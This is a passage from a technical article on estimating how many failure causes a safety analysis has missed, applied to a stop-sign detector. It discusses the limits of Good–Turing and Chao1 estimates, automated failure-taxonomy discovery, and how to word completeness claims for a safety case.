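The estimates assume that the failures are independent. If the team counted frames instead of signs, a single sign behind a hedge could count as 30 failures. Very few failure types would then occur only once, and the Good–Turing estimate would fall towards zero even though the list had not improved.

The methods also assume that the probability of each type stays the same. Böhme tested them on a fuzzer, a program that feeds generated inputs to other software to find bugs. After ten minutes, the fuzzer had reached 70.5% of the tested program's code, and the formula predicted that it would reach 71.7% after fifteen. It actually reached 83.3%, because the fuzzer adjusts its inputs based on which ones reach new code. A camera update or the first snow could also abruptly change the causes of missed signs.

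The results apply only to failures that the sample could have included. Böhme compares this to a net that cannot catch species smaller than its mesh. If the team learns of a missed sign only when a driver brakes hard, its sample excludes any sign that the driver also missed.

Sorting errors strongly affect the estimates because the formulas depend on the rarest types. Suppose four of the 12 types seen once are really common types that someone filed under a new name. Correcting the error reduces S to 26 and f1 to 8, which lowers the Good–Turing estimate from 6% to 4% and Chao1 from 42 types to 31.

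Small samples can give false reassurance. If a team has investigated only ten failures, five each of two types, f1 is zero and so is the estimate. *An interpretable Good–Turing restart criterion for k-means++* (2026) uses the estimate to decide when a clustering program can stop. It warns that the estimate varies so much in small samples that a rule based on it alone may stop the program too early.

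Even a good estimate does not measure severity. An unseen type is probably rare, but it may also be the worst, partly because teams tend to find and fix frequent problems first. Suppose a common type makes up 20% of failures and does one unit of harm each time, while an unseen type makes up 0.1% and does 1,000 units. The common type then contributes 0.2 units of expected harm per failure, and the unseen type contributes 1. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) notes that most existing results apply only to the total probability of all unseen events, so they do not show how likely any particular one is.

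One version of Pal and colleagues' measure weights each state by its risk. In their example, a state needs 150 recordings to count as supported. Walking has 307, so it adds nothing to the total. Falling forwards and falling backwards have 122 each and the highest weight, so they add the most. The weighting helps with states that someone has already named, but nobody can assign a weight to one that is not on the list. Pal and colleagues also calculated their results from observed frequencies rather than with the Good–Turing estimate, so states without recordings count as zero.

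### Finding failure types automatically

Some methods build a list of failure types from the failures themselves. In an early example, *Fibres of Failure*, Carlsson, Carlsson and Vejdemo-Johansson (2018) trained a network to read handwritten digits, then added noise to the images, which lowered its accuracy from 99% to 40%. Their program grouped images that produced similar network activity and similar errors, and found about 40 failure modes. It kept only groups of at least 15 images. In the example with 200 missed signs, that rule would remove all 18 types that occurred once or twice, the types the estimates depend on.

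Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*, work with video from robots and vehicles:

1. A program selects the frames around each failure in which the scene changes noticeably.
2. A vision-language model describes what happened and suggests a cause.
3. A language model sorts the suggested causes into types several times, with differently worded instructions, and then merges the results into one list.
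4. The language model assigns each failure to the types on the list and flags any that fit none.

The method was tested on 100 simulated videos of robots failing at kitchen tasks, for which experts had defined eight failure modes. The merged list covered all eight, while single runs averaged a coverage score of 0.90 out of 1. A language model judged how well the lists matched. However, agreement with the experts' list does not show that either list is complete.

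The explanations of single failures were less reliable, agreeing with the experts' in 76% of the simulated videos and 57% of the videos of a real robot. Gupta and colleagues warn that the model can produce plausible but incorrect explanations. A team that applies Good–Turing to such a list therefore has to check the rare types by hand.

The method also produced a list from 1,500 dashcam videos of crashes and near misses. The videos were of human drivers because no public collection of failures by self-driving cars was available. The types in the list, such as rear-end collisions and unsafe lane changes, closely resemble the US Department of Transportation's list of pre-crash situations. The comparison is a useful check of a list against incident data, but the language model may have learned the standard categories from its training text, so the match is not fully independent.

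An incomplete list can still be useful. Gupta and colleagues collected 40,000 extra training samples for an office-navigation robot in places that resembled the discovered failure types, such as areas with featureless walls. The robot's failure rate fell from 46% to 18%, compared with 34% when the same number of samples came from random places.

Gupta and colleagues state that "there is no single canonical failure taxonomy", because different methods can group the same data in different but equally useful ways. The failures that their method flags as fitting no type may be its most valuable result for completing a catalogue, since each could become a new entry. But the method starts from recorded failures, so it cannot discover a type of failure that nobody has recorded.

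### The row for unlisted causes

The worksheet needs a row for missed signs whose cause is not on the list. This row relies on controls that work whatever the cause. The occurrence rating is based on the estimate that 6% of misses have an unseen cause. The detection rating is high because the team cannot write a test for a condition it has not thought of. If the team regularly compared the detector's reports with the map on randomly chosen drives, a detection rating of 6 would be reasonable and the risk priority number would fall to 162. All ratings are illustrative.

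| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item | Trained stop-sign detector |
| Failure mode | Stop sign missed |
| Cause: insufficiency | Not yet identified |
| Cause: trigger | Not yet identified |
| Local effect | No stop sign in the object database |
| End effect | Vehicle does not halt in time |
| Controls | Map of known stop signs from the road authority's records; lower speed near junctions; investigation of every reported miss |
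| Ratings | Severity 9, occurrence 3, detection 9; risk priority number 243 |

### What a team can claim instead

A team can claim that its search for causes of failure was thorough and state how much the search has probably missed, but it should not claim to have identified every cause. *Towards a Completeness Argumentation for Scenario Concepts* (2024) takes a similar approach to test scenarios. It aims for "sufficient completeness" and treats the completeness of the scenario set separately from coverage.

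Using a well-known catalogue is not enough to show that a list of causes is complete. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) accepts a checklist of typical requirements to help support a completeness argument, but calls for experts to review whether every item is relevant and whether the list is sufficient. The same review makes sense for a list of causes.

The claim also needs a rate per use, because a share of failures does not show how often a car will meet an unknown cause. ISO 21448 requires such an estimate. As *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) explains, the standard's process ends with an estimate of how likely the system is to encounter unknown scenarios that lead to hazardous behaviour. If the 200 missed signs came from 100,000 approaches to stop signs, the estimated rate of misses from unseen causes is

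200/100,000 × 6% = 0.012%

or about one approach in 8,300. For the stop-sign detector, the team could then defend the following statements:

- The failure modes cover every output that breaches the specification, and the team has recorded the argument for each division.
- The team has compared its causes with named editions of named catalogues, carried out a guideword study, and recorded why it rejected any entries.
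- In a representative sample of 200 missed signs, the team found 30 types of cause. It estimates that 6% of future misses, or one approach in 8,300, will have a cause outside those 30.
- Any one cause responsible for at least 1.5% of misses had a 95% chance of appearing in the sample.
- The map and the lower speed near junctions also protect against causes that the team has not identified.
- These statements apply to one release of the detector, with one camera and one ODD, and the team will review them whenever any of these changes.
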